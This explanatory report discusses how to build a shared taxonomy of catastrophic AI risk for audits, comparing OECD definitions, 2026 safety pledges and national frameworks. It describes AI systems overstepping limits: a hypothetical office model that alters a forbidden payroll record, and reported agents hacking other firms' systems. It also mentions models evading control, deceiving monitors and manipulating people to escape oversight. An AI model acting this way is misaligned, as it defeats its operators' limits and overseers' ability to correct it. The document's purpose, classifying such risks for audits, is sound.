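# Designing a shared taxonomy of catastrophic AI risk for international safety audits

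## What a shared risk taxonomy is and why audits need one

A risk taxonomy is an ordered set of defined risk categories, with rules for placing a case in one of them. It is shared when people in different organizations and countries use the same categories in the same way. In AI safety, auditors have the most immediate use for one. They are outsiders who check a developer's claims about the safety of its models, mainly frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the current limit of capability. A developer usually sells the same model in many countries, so auditors in several of them may examine it, and a regulator in one country will want to read what an auditor in another has found.

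A list of AI risks such as "cyberattack, biological misuse, loss of control, bias" may be enough for a speech or a research agenda, but an auditor needs a taxonomy to classify actual cases. For example, if an AI system breaks into a hospital's computers without being told to, the case could be a cyberattack or loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. A taxonomy defines each term and has a placing rule, which determines where a case goes when it fits two definitions. It also has severity levels, the steps on an agreed scale of how bad a harm is, because a category alone does not separate a break-in that took up a clerk's afternoon from one that closed an emergency ward.

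### Basic vocabulary

Some of the terms already have international definitions. *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets them out for the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy democracies, after a review of more than thirty frameworks, standards and laws. Experts and officials deliberated for over 18 months, according to *Name it to tame it*, an OECD article on the paper.

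The definitions depend on the concept of harm. Perset and Aranda list four kinds: injury to people's health, including mental health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI incident is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to one of these harms. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. The OECD also counts near misses as hazards, meaning events that could have led to an incident but did not because somebody intervened or by luck. In the same paper, risk depends on both the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. For example, the risk of an explosion at a chemical plant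 is greater if many people live nearby. To assess a risk, somebody therefore has to estimate its probability as well as assign a severity level.

The remaining terms come from testing models. A capability is something a model can do, such as finding flaws in software. Whether it becomes a hazard depends on who can use the model and with what safeguards, since people who defend computer networks want the same skill. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A threshold is the point on a scale at which a duty begins, such as a duty to report or to test further. An audit is an independent check of a developer's safety claims, systems and practices against stated criteria, which the auditor needs as a basis for judgment. Auditors may run evaluations and use the results to judge those claims. For example, if an evaluation found that a model solved 40 tasks out of 100, an auditor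 could conclude that the developer's claim that the model could not do such tasks was false.

Perset and Aranda wrote their definitions for reporting incidents, not for auditing. Most of what an auditor finds has not hurt anyone yet, so nearly every finding would be a hazard. The four kinds of harm are not much use for dividing those hazards either. A model that helps a novice grow a pathogen and a model that resists shutdown could both lead to injury to health, but the developer would have to fix them in quite different ways.

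The paper also illustrates how hard it is to write rules for assigning harms to categories. Its rule for intellectual property places violations of authors' and personal rights under breaches of rights, and violations of industrial property rights under harm to property. Harm to elections can count as disruption of infrastructure in countries that treat elections as critical infrastructure, but elsewhere it counts as harm to communities. Perset and Aranda likewise let each country decide how bad an incident must be to rank as serious, the first of the OECD's higher severity terms. They did this deliberately so that the definitions would work across borders and still leave governments some room, without which there might have been no agreement. But two countries can then correctly record the same event under different headings in their statistics.

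### One fault, two filings

In a hypothetical example, a company sells a model that does office work on its own. Two auditors, one in Country A and one in Country B, test it in the same month. Each sets up a simulated company network, asks the model to reconcile a batch of invoices, and forbids it to touch the payroll server. In 6 runs out of 100, the model changes a payroll record anyway to finish the job. Both auditors notice this and report it honestly.

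| | Auditor in Country A | Auditor in Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Heading | Cybersecurity | Loss of control |
| Name of the finding | Unauthorized access | Misaligned autonomous behavior |
| Type of record | Incident | Near miss |
| Severity | Medium, on a scale of low, medium and high | 4, on a scale of 1 to 5 |
| What the severity measures | Damage in the test | Damage that could follow on a real network |

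An official in a third country who receives both reports cannot tell whether the model has one fault or two, and cannot convert "medium" into a 4 because the two scales measure different things. Meanwhile, the developer tightens the access rights on the payroll server and tells Country A that the problem is solved. That is true of the cybersecurity problem Country A recorded, but the model is still prone to go past an instruction and will do so on some other server. At the end of the year, Country A's statistics show one more cybersecurity problem and Country B's show one more case of loss of control, so a reader of both might conclude that models fail differently in the two countries.

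With a shared taxonomy, both auditors would have worked from the same few rules. They might say that a system "exceeds permission" when it takes an action its instructions forbid. They might file each finding by what the AI system did, note the kind of computer affected in a separate field, and grade severity by the worst plausible outcome in the use the developer has announced. Following the OECD, they would classify this finding as a hazard because nobody was harmed, and not as a near miss, because nobody could have been harmed on a simulated network. If the server had been real and an engineer had restored the record the day before hundreds of people were due their wages, it would have been a near miss. If those people had gone unpaid, it would have been an incident.

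Other rules would have made the two reports just as comparable, as long as both auditors followed the same one. For example, a taxonomy could put everything that touches a computer network under cybersecurity. The reports would still match, but the more worrying part of the finding would be harder to see. Shared terms also cannot make up for a weak test. If Country B's auditor had run ten trials and never seen the fault, the auditor would have had no finding to file.

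Using the same term for two different risks is arguably worse than using different terms for the same risk. Two auditors may both write "loss of control", one about a model that ignores a command to stop and the other about a company that has nobody on duty at night to give the command. Because the reports look alike, no one has a reason to check whether they describe the same thing.

Faults like the one in the example have already occurred outside tests. According to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), OpenAI and Anthropic reported in 2026 that their AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) had hacked into other companies' systems. One reader could reasonably classify those events under cybersecurity and another under loss of control.

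### What governments and companies have promised

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting of political leaders, AI executives and researchers that produced a joint text. The Government of the Netherlands published it as the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and the Élysée published it as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards, tools and methods. They agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations "in a standardized format to ensure comparability", and to create a public repository that might hold test protocols, benchmarks and risk assessments. They only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing incident reporting arrangements "to align on incident classification",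 and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help, without promising to adopt a single classification.

The signatories also promise independent third-party evaluation and strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognize. These standards can differ between countries, which makes common terms more important. Evaluators' findings will be comparable only if some common framework applies across countries.

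The signatories single out dangerous misuse, particularly in the cyber and CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) fields, and risks from growing autonomy or misalignment, including loss of control. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The signatories also refer twice to "systemic risks" without defining the phrase, which has different meanings in EU law, finance and AI safety reports. The text does not mention unequal treatment of groups.

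The nine governments on the Dutch list are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Other counts exist because the list changed within a day or so. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including Sakana AI, which is not on the Dutch list. It also notes that the text remained open to new endorsements.

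Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. The two countries with the largest AI industries are therefore outside the arrangement. Stanciuc also reported that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth, and pointed out that it contains no shared risk limits. The signatories could hardly have set such limits yet, because they have no common scale for measuring risk.

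In the United States, President Donald Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball noted in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House had announced no means of enforcement. The signatories acknowledged that it may later make sense to turn the steps into law, as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

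Each company promises four layers of control: internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that makes sure the controls work, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The clauses that Free Press Journal quoted in *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* mention cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and oblige the companies to keep their models from hacking into technical systems or gaining unintended access to them.

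Under the accord, the external auditor assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This clause concerns the controls and not the models themselves, although The Straits Times described it as a check on whether AI systems work as their designers intended. On a literal reading, a company with modest controls would pass if they worked as planned. Each company also decides what its own controls are intended to do, so six auditors may well end up applying six different standards.

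The accord originally had no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on deadlines. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), quoting the news site Semafor, describes the accord as nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines. By 31 December 2026, each of the six companies (with SpaceX now in the place of xAI, which it has absorbed) is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to aim for a first compliance review by its board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the commitments concerns a common format for their findings. The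 order is also a little strange, since the companies must hire auditors a month before the standards are due. The auditors could perhaps help write the standards, but they would then be checking their own work.

Neither text gives auditors the categories they are to use. Both name risk areas, but without definitions, a rule for cases that fit two areas, or a scale of severity. The Paris signatories promised to build a framework and did not claim to have one already. They want to share information on "serious cyber and AI control incidents", but they do not specify what makes an incident serious, or where a cyber incident ends and an AI control incident begins. This makes the payroll fault in the constructed example hard to classify. Under the White House accord it is unintended access to a technical system, which appears in the same clause as cybersecurity, while under the Paris Declaration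 it could be a cyber matter or a risk from growing autonomy. Anthropic and OpenAI signed both texts, so outside experts may soon be examining the same models under both. The United States and China would also need common names for the AI incident channel they agreed in September to set up, which Rugaber and colleagues mentioned in passing.

The order in which designers build a taxonomy matters because each decision limits the ones after it. They first choose what to classify, such as capabilities, events or harms, and how to arrange it. They compare the lists that countries and companies already use so they can reuse good names. They then decide how much harm counts as catastrophic. Next they define the individual risks, beginning with biological misuse and going on to autonomous escalation, in which an AI system raises the stakes of a situation without a human decision. They also define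 systemic bias, which is unequal treatment of groups that recurs across many decisions because of how people built or used a system, and decide whether it belongs in a taxonomy of catastrophic risk at all. After that they turn each category into questions auditors can ask and findings they can record, and give the same cases to different auditors to see whether their answers agree. Finally, they must persuade countries to adopt the taxonomy and must update it as the models change.

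## Choosing what to classify and how to arrange it

### Capability, event, pathway or harm

Designers have to decide what kind of thing the taxonomy classifies before they can name any categories. It could be a capability of the model, an event, the resulting harm, or the whole pathway leading to that harm. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates these for CBRN weapons. The capability is anything the model can do that could help someone make such a weapon, the event is the weapon's release, and the harm is mass injury and loss of life. The pathway is the chain of steps from the capability to the harm. Chin calls the capability a "hazard", meaning a potential source of harm. The OECD uses the same word for events and circumstances, so a taxonomy that borrows from both must choose one meaning.

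Capability is the natural unit for an audit before release. The public has not used the model yet, so there are usually no events or harms to record, and the auditor can only test what the model can do and what it tends to do. Tendencies matter as much as skills. In the payroll example, the fault was that the model edited a record against its instructions, not that it was able to edit one.

Incident reports are better classified by event and harm than by capability, because the person who files one knows roughly what happened and who was hurt but often doesn't know which capability was responsible. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, a research project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lets users compare real incidents by risk domain, type and severity of harm, and number of people affected.

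A regulator will also want to know whether the faults that auditors find before release are the ones that later hurt people. A recorded pathway can show this, unlike separate lists of capabilities and harms. Recording pathways involves some guesswork, since each pathway in Chin's paper is only one scenario out of many. Some pathways also contain no event. In Chin's example of environmental risk, data centers raise carbon emissions continuously and no single event triggers the harm. A taxonomy of events alone would leave out standing conditions like this one, which continue and affect many people but have no event that starts or ends them.

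The right choice depends on the taxonomy's purpose. Nickerson, Varshney and Muntermann (2013), in *A method for taxonomy development and its application in information systems*, advise designers to start with a "meta-characteristic", the broad property from which all the others follow, and to base it on what users need. In their example, buyers who care about a computer's processing power need a taxonomy based on processors and memory, while those who care about applications need one based on how people interact with the machine. For audits before release, a reasonable meta-characteristic would be "what the model can do, or tends to do, that could lead to catastrophic harm".

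### Three existing structures

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts risks into three categories by how the harm comes about. Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to cause harm, and it includes cyberattacks and biological and chemical risks. Malfunctions occur when the system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways, and they include loss of control. Systemic risks, such as effects on jobs, arise from widespread deployment across society and the economy. These are probably the categories officials know best, because over 100 experts contributed to the report and more than 30 countries and international organizations nominated members of its advisory panel.

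The 2026 edition states that its categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. For example, it puts manipulation under misuse, but notes that products built to hold users' attention can manipulate people without anyone intending it, and that a system might manipulate people to escape oversight. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental impacts, but the 2026 edition leaves them out because it has a narrower scope, limited to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Designers should therefore not read its list as a ranking of what matters.

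The term "systemic" can also cause confusion. Bengio and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act uses it for general-purpose models that pose "risks of large-scale harm". The risk of someone making a pathogen with a model's help would therefore fall under misuse in their report but under systemic risk in EU law.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, described in *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), is much larger. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and classifies them in two ways. The causal taxonomy covers whether a human or an AI system caused the risk (entity), whether the outcome was intentional (intent), and whether it occurs before or after deployment (timing), with an "other" option for each. The domain taxonomy has seven areas, such as "Malicious Actors" and "AI System Safety, Failures, & Limitations", with 24 subdomains.

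Because cause and domain are separate, a user can search the database for, for example, every unintentional risk that comes from an AI system, in any domain. But the domains do not all classify the same kind of thing. On the project's website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, subdomain 4.3 covers the use of AI to develop weapons, which is an activity, while 7.2 covers AI systems with dangerous capabilities, including for weapons development. Many cases will fit both.

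Chin covers only six catastrophic risks. Two are CBRN weapons and cyber offense, and two are forms of loss of control, one sudden and one gradual. The others are environmental damage and international conflict brought on by the race to develop AI. The paper describes each along seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What it records | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether somebody means to cause the harm | Intentional, unintentional |
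| Competency | Whether the model succeeds at something unwanted or fails at something wanted | Competent, incompetent |
| Entity | Who or what the risk comes from | Humans, AI, a combination |
| Polarity | Whether one agent or several interacting agents cause the harm | Single-agent, multi-agent |
| Linearity | Whether the harm follows a direct path or comes from feedback and cascades | Linear, non-linear |
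| Reach | Whether the harm stays with those involved or spills over to others | Internalized, externalized |
| Order | Whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one | First-order, second-order |

This is the most detailed description of the three, though it is one researcher's judgment and not always consistent. For example, the competency and order of gradual loss of control are both "variable" in the text but "competent" and "first-order" in the summary table. Chin acknowledges that the choice of dimensions is subjective and that the scheme doesn't assign probability or severity.

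### One case under three structures

In a hypothetical case, a tester examines a model before its release by posing as a person with no laboratory training who wants to cause an outbreak and asking for help with a dangerous pathogen. The developer has trained the model to refuse such requests, but the model gives some useful help. An auditor might code this finding under each structure as follows.

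| | Bengio and colleagues | MIT Repository | Chin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heading | Misuse, biological and chemical risks | 4.3 (weapons and mass harm) or 7.2 (dangerous capabilities) | CBRN |
| Who causes it | A person, by the definition of misuse | Human | Humans |
| Intent | Deliberate, by the definition of misuse | Intentional | Intentional |
| Timing | No field | Post-deployment | No field |
| Model's performance | No field | No field | Competent |
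| Who suffers | No field | No field | Internalized |
| Severity | No field | No field | No field |

All three place the blame on a person who intends harm, but they differ on the model's role. Chin's "competent" describes a model that succeeded at something unwanted, but the model also failed to refuse as its developer wanted. An auditor who thought the failed refusal was the main problem could put the case under malfunctions in the *International AI Safety Report*. Timing is also hard to classify, because the harm would come after deployment but the auditor found the fault before it. A hurried auditor might well enter the date of the test.

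Chin's value for reach, "internalized", looks like a mistake. The paper defines the term as consequences that mostly stay with the people or entities directly involved, but the victims of an outbreak had nothing to do with making the pathogen.

If the tester instead plays a curious student who asks for the same help without understanding the danger, the model gives the same answer and the developer has the same fault to fix. But the *International AI Safety Report* no longer classifies the case as misuse, because nobody is trying to cause harm. In the MIT Repository, "intentional" becomes "unintentional", and 4.3 no longer fits because its parent domain covers only intentional misuse. Chin's CBRN profile does not fit either, because it covers only intentional cases. An auditor cannot know who will use a model after release, so for this kind of audit it is better to classify the finding by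 capability than by the user's intent, and to record the assumed intent separately.

### Why categories overlap and how facets help

Textbooks on classification usually say that categories should not overlap and should together leave nothing out. Nickerson and colleagues build both rules into their definition of a taxonomy as a set of dimensions D₁ to Dₙ, each with at least two characteristics, in which every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension. If a dimension were "color" with the characteristics "red" and "blue", no object could be both and none could be green.

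Lists of AI risks break the rule against overlap because their headings come from different points on the pathway. "Misuse" is a cause, "cyberattack" is an event and "job losses" are a harm, and a single case can involve all three. The rule against gaps is hard to keep because the technology changes. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) compared 18 frameworks and found that every binding one was finalized before or while AI agents came into use. Only a few frameworks from 2025 and later cover agents directly.

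A facet is one independent question that the auditor asks of every case, such as who caused it or what harm it did. Nickerson and colleagues call this a "dimension". Categories need to be exclusive only within each facet, so the auditor does not have to choose between headings that describe different parts of the case, such as "cyberattack" and "loss of control". For example, the auditor could classify the hospital break-in from the first section as "AI system acting against instructions" under cause, "unauthorized access" under event and "disruption of critical infrastructure" under harm.

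Facets also have drawbacks. The MIT Repository's three causal questions, with three options each, allow 27 combinations, and Chin's seven dimensions allow 192. Most of these will never occur, and if two countries compared their findings combination by combination, most of the counts would be zero or one. A shared taxonomy therefore still needs one main facet to supply the headings for reports and statistics. Some facets may also add little. Chin's profiles for CBRN and cyber offense differ only in the entity, which is "humans" for one and "variable" for the other.

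Chin's summary table uses "variable" in 9 of its 42 cells, which conflicts with Nickerson and colleagues' requirement of exactly one value per dimension. This happens because Chin classifies whole classes of risk. Some cyberattacks come from people and some might come from AI systems acting alone, so no single value fits them all. Each particular attack does have one value, even if the auditor can only write "unknown", so facets work best when auditors apply them to individual findings.

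### When to stop adding categories

A designer can always think of another category, so Nickerson and colleagues have the designer choose the stopping conditions, along with the meta-characteristic, before starting. The designer then works in rounds, each time either grouping actual cases by what they have in common or proposing categories from theory and looking for cases that fit. After each round, the designer checks the conditions and stops if they are met.

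Some conditions are objective. The designer must have examined all the cases or a representative sample, and the last round must not have added, merged or split any category. There must be no duplicates, and every category must contain at least one case. Other conditions need judgment. The taxonomy should be concise, detailed enough to tell cases apart, comprehensive, easy to extend and useful for explaining the cases. Nickerson and colleagues suggest five to nine dimensions as a rough guide to conciseness.

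Chin's scheme has seven dimensions but fails the condition that no category be empty, since none of the six risks is "incompetent" and none comes from "a combination" of humans and AI. According to Nickerson and colleagues, the designer must then either find a case for each empty category or remove it. That is sound advice for mobile apps, which they used to demonstrate the method, but risky for catastrophes. If the designer counted only real events, a category for AI-assisted pandemics would be empty, and deleting it would be a mistake. Counting test findings and constructed cases as well solves this problem. The designer can then delete a category if nobody can write even one plausible case for it.

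The method does not guarantee a good taxonomy. Its inventors admit that the surest evidence of a taxonomy's usefulness is that people use it, which a designer cannot know in advance. Eight years later, *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) found that researchers were applying the method inconsistently and needed more guidance on evaluating their taxonomies.

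### Design principles from audit practice

Galdon Clavell and colleagues work for Eticas, a company that sells AI audits, and disclose this commercial interest. Their taxonomy draws on audits of more than fifty systems, and they set out seven principles behind it.

Eticas's taxonomy has 10 categories, 21 sub-groups and 70 subcategories. Its most practical principle is to split a risk if auditors would need two different methods to assess it, and to merge two risks if auditors would always test them together. A related principle is that the level of detail should suit an auditor's workload, and a typical audit covers ten to thirty subcategories. The rule for splitting and merging gives designers a better guide than taste, but categories defined by test methods change whenever the methods do, which makes statistics hard to compare from year to year. An international taxonomy could keep its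 main headings fixed and apply the rule only at the lowest level.

Eticas also separates risks from mechanisms, the ways a risk shows itself. For example, a model may leak personal data because it memorized the data in training, or because one person entered the data in a conversation and the model revealed it to another. The risk is the same, but the tests and severity thresholds differ. Eticas gives memorization its highest severity rating when the model reveals the data in 30% of trials, but gives leaks of data entered in conversation that rating only at 60%, because people who enter data themselves are somewhat aware of the exposure.

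Each subcategory has a tag for the stage at which auditors can best assess it: data collection, training or deployment. A maturity label marks it as established or emerging, so a new risk can have a provisional place before people agree on how to test for it. Currently, 32 subcategories are established and 38 are emerging. The two remaining principles are to map every category to outside frameworks, giving laws more weight than research papers, and to publish the categories with permanent identifiers that software can read.

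Governments could adopt all seven principles, but they should not copy Eticas's practice of publishing its established categories while keeping most of the mechanisms and severity thresholds private. That is understandable for a company, but if countries did this, their auditors would share the names of risks without knowing whether they graded them the same way. The principles also have little track record with catastrophic risk, since Eticas mostly lists systems such as facial recognition, housing-priority scores and government chatbots.

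### Signs of a bad structure

The easiest sign to spot is a growing "other" category. A few odd cases are normal, but if auditors filed 60 of 200 findings under "other", the taxonomy would be missing something. The remedy is to read those findings, group similar ones and run another round of Nickerson's method.

Double counting is hard to notice. If auditors report 100 findings and file 30 of them under both misuse and malfunctions, the category totals add up to 130. A minister who compares that sum with last year's may wrongly announce that AI risk has risen. To prevent this, auditors can give each finding one identifier and one main heading, and officials can count identifiers instead of adding up the category totals.

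Another bad sign is a list that mixes causes with harms. Galdon Clavell and colleagues criticize the MIT Repository for listing "dataset bias", "discriminatory outcomes" and "lack of diversity in development teams" side by side, although a lack of diversity may cause dataset bias, which may in turn cause discriminatory outcomes. They accept that this problem comes with collecting other people's lists. But an auditor who used such a list could record one problem three times.

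### A sample record

The constructed pathogen case could produce the record below. The category code and the severity scale are invented for the example.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Finding A-0114, category BIO-1 (model gives help with biological weapons) |
| Version | Taxonomy 1.0 |
| Cause | Human, intentional (assumed for the test); the model had the capability and failed to refuse |
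| Pathway | Model helps a novice, novice produces a pathogen, pathogen is released, outbreak follows; the test covered only the model's help |
| Harm | Injury to health, potential; nobody harmed |
| Severity | 5 on a scale of 1 to 5, for the worst plausible outcome after public release |
| Confidence | High that the model gave the help; low that a real novice could succeed with it |

The version field matters because identifiers change. In a paper on the MIT Repository, the weapons subdomain is numbered 4.2. On the current website of the MIT AI Risk Initiative, it is 4.3, and 4.2 is fraud and scams. Someone who looked up an old record without knowing its version could mistake a bioweapons finding for one about fraud. Eticas avoids this by keeping retired identifiers and redirecting them to their replacements.

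Auditors rate confidence in two parts, one for the model's answer, which they saw, and one for what a novice could do with it, which they can only estimate. With a single rating of "medium", a reader could not tell whether to repeat the test or to study novices. Auditors also rate confidence separately from severity. If they lowered the severity whenever they were unsure, a possible catastrophe with thin evidence would look the same as a well-documented minor problem.

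## Comparing the lists that countries and companies already use

Most of the categories an auditor needs already appear in some law, code or company policy. Borrowing them saves work, and governments will probably accept a definition more readily if it resembles one they already use. But published lists often use one name for two different risks, or two names for the same risk. To find these mismatches, a designer can build a crosswalk, a table showing how closely the categories in one list match those in another.

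### How to build a crosswalk

The designer begins by collecting the official texts and recording the version, date and legal force of each. News reports are a poor substitute. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), providers of the most advanced models must guard against four dangers: cyber risks, manipulation, people losing control of AI, and harm to fundamental rights. The EU's Code of Practice also lists four risks, but its list begins with CBRN weapons and does not include fundamental rights. A designer who relied on the news story would have left biological weapons out of the EU column.

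Laws change quickly, so a comparison depends on which versions it uses. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, originally used the term "critical harm", according to the text published by the New York State Senate. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses "catastrophic risk" and a lower casualty figure. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Comparing New York with California using the 2025 text would show a difference that no longer exists.

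The designer then copies the exact wording of every category in the original language. TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published the newest Chinese list, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), with an English translation. The Chinese contents page uses one term, *yansheng*, for one of its three groups of risks. The English contents page translates it as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another, so a reader who doesn't know Chinese could count four groups.

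Checking the exact wording also shows when a familiar phrase is used in an unusual sense. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2025), Framework 2.0, the 2025 edition, uses "loss of control" to mean losing control of knowledge about missiles and weapons of mass destruction, which terrorists could use to make weapons. The same framework separately discusses people losing control of advanced AI. Software that matched categories by keyword might well put both risks under one heading.

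Next, the designer writes a working definition for each row of the table and compares every list with it. Two questions settle most of the marks:

| Is there a case that fits the list's category but not the row? | Is there a case that fits the row but not the list's category? | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Equal |
| Yes | No | Broader |
| No | Yes | Narrower |
| Yes | Yes | Overlapping |

For example, the RAISE Act covers a model "providing expert-level assistance in the creation or release of" a CBRN weapon. Suppose the row is "biological misuse" and its working definition is "AI helps someone cause disease deliberately". The row leaves out expert help with a chemical weapon, which the law covers, but includes basic help with a pathogen, which the law probably doesn't cover. The mark is therefore "overlapping", although most readers would have guessed "equal" or "broader".

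If nothing in the list covers any part of the row, the mark is "absent". This is the hardest mark to justify, because the designer may have missed the relevant clause. In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) recorded a "confirmed absence" only after a researcher had searched every class of official source and an outside expert had seen the results and pointed to nothing further. Otherwise they wrote "coverage uncertain" and kept looking. A crosswalk needs both marks, since a blank cell could mean either.

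Finally, a second person marks the same table without seeing the first person's answers. Suppose the two agree on 29 of 35 cells. They could settle the other six by discussion, but they should first check whether the working definition is vague, because auditors will later have trouble with the same wording.

### What the EU Code lists

The EU's Code of Practice has the most elaborate structure of the texts compared here. It is voluntary, and companies use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

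The risk appendix of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, has four parts. One lists five types of risk: to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Another describes the nature of the risks, with three essential characteristics, such as the ability to spread at scale, and six contributing ones, such as speed and irreversibility. A third lists sources of risk: 14 model capabilities, 10 model propensities (tendencies to behave in some way) and 13 other factors, such as access to tools or weak security. The last part names four "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

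Companies that sign the Code must always assess the four specified risks. They must also go through the five types and look for other risks, so the four are a minimum. Like the facets described earlier, the Code's structure separates what a model can do from the harm that might follow. A hurried reader could miss that the Code mentions bias. It is not one of the four specified risks, but "discriminatory bias" is one of the ten propensities, and non-discrimination is among the examples of what a model might put at risk.

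### The crosswalk

The table below compares five sets of rules with seven working definitions. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act share a column because their definitions match, which is rare. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, points out that the two laws define catastrophic risk the same way, and the three kinds of conduct quoted in a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 match the New York text word for word. The table's marks ignore how many casualties or how much damage each text requires.

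| Row and working definition | EU Code | California and New York | China's Framework (version) | South Korea's Framework Act | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological misuse: AI helps someone cause disease deliberately | Broader: all CBRN attacks, and accidents | Overlapping: all CBRN weapons, but only "expert-level assistance" | Broader (2.0): also nuclear, chemical and missile weapons | Absent | Uncertain |
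| Other weapons: AI helps someone make or use chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons | Broader: also biological, and accidents | Overlapping: also biological, but only "expert-level assistance" | Overlapping (2.0): adds biological weapons and missiles, does not name radiological | Absent | Uncertain |
| Cyber offence: AI carries out cyberattacks or makes them much easier | Narrower: large-scale, sophisticated attacks | Narrower: attacks with no meaningful human oversight | Equal (3.0, preface): more automated, larger and smarter attacks | Overlapping: critical infrastructure | Narrower: AI-assisted exploitation of software flaws |
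| Manipulation: AI distorts the beliefs or behavior of many people or of powerful decision-makers | Equal | Absent | Overlapping (2.0): disinformation | Absent | Uncertain |
| Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system | Equal | Overlapping: a model "evading the control" of its developer or user | Broader (3.0): also AI progress as a whole outrunning human control | Absent | Overlapping: human approval for autonomous critical actions |
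| Military escalation: AI raises the stakes in a conflict between states without a human decision | Absent | Absent | Uncertain (2.0): "potential weaponization" | Absent: the Act exempts AI used only for defense | Uncertain |
| Bias: unequal treatment of groups recurs across many decisions | Overlapping: a source of risk, not a specified risk | Absent | Overlapping (2.0): a technical fault | Broader: fundamental rights | Uncertain |

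The Chinese column mixes two versions of TC260's framework. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported that TC260 released Framework 3.0 on 14 September 2026 with an updated classification of risks. The entries marked 2.0 are based on Carnegie Endowment's analysis and Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025), so a designer would have to check them against the new text before using them. TC260 also writes technical standards, such as Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. A full crosswalk would include a separate column for that standard, since a framework and a standard can list different risks and carry different weight.

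The South Korean and Indian columns follow Schwab and colleagues. They found that South Korea's Act names no catastrophic risk and refers instead to general risk, critical infrastructure, public health, fundamental rights and financial stability. Where the South Korean column says "absent", a company must still manage risks such as biological weapons, because a general duty to manage risk covers them. India's column combines its national guidelines with notices from CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team. Much of this column is uncertain because Schwab and colleagues report most risks as totals across all the jurisdictions they studied.

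The cyber row shows that two lists can share a heading but cover different cases. If a criminal gang directs every step of a model's attack on a hospital, the attack fits the EU Code but not the American laws, which cover cyberattacks only where no human meaningfully supervises the model. The word "deception" can also refer to different risks. In New York, a model's "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" can be a critical safety incident. This provision concerns a model that hides its behavior from the people monitoring it, so it belongs with loss of control, but a search for "deception" would also turn up the EU Code's clause on manipulating the public.

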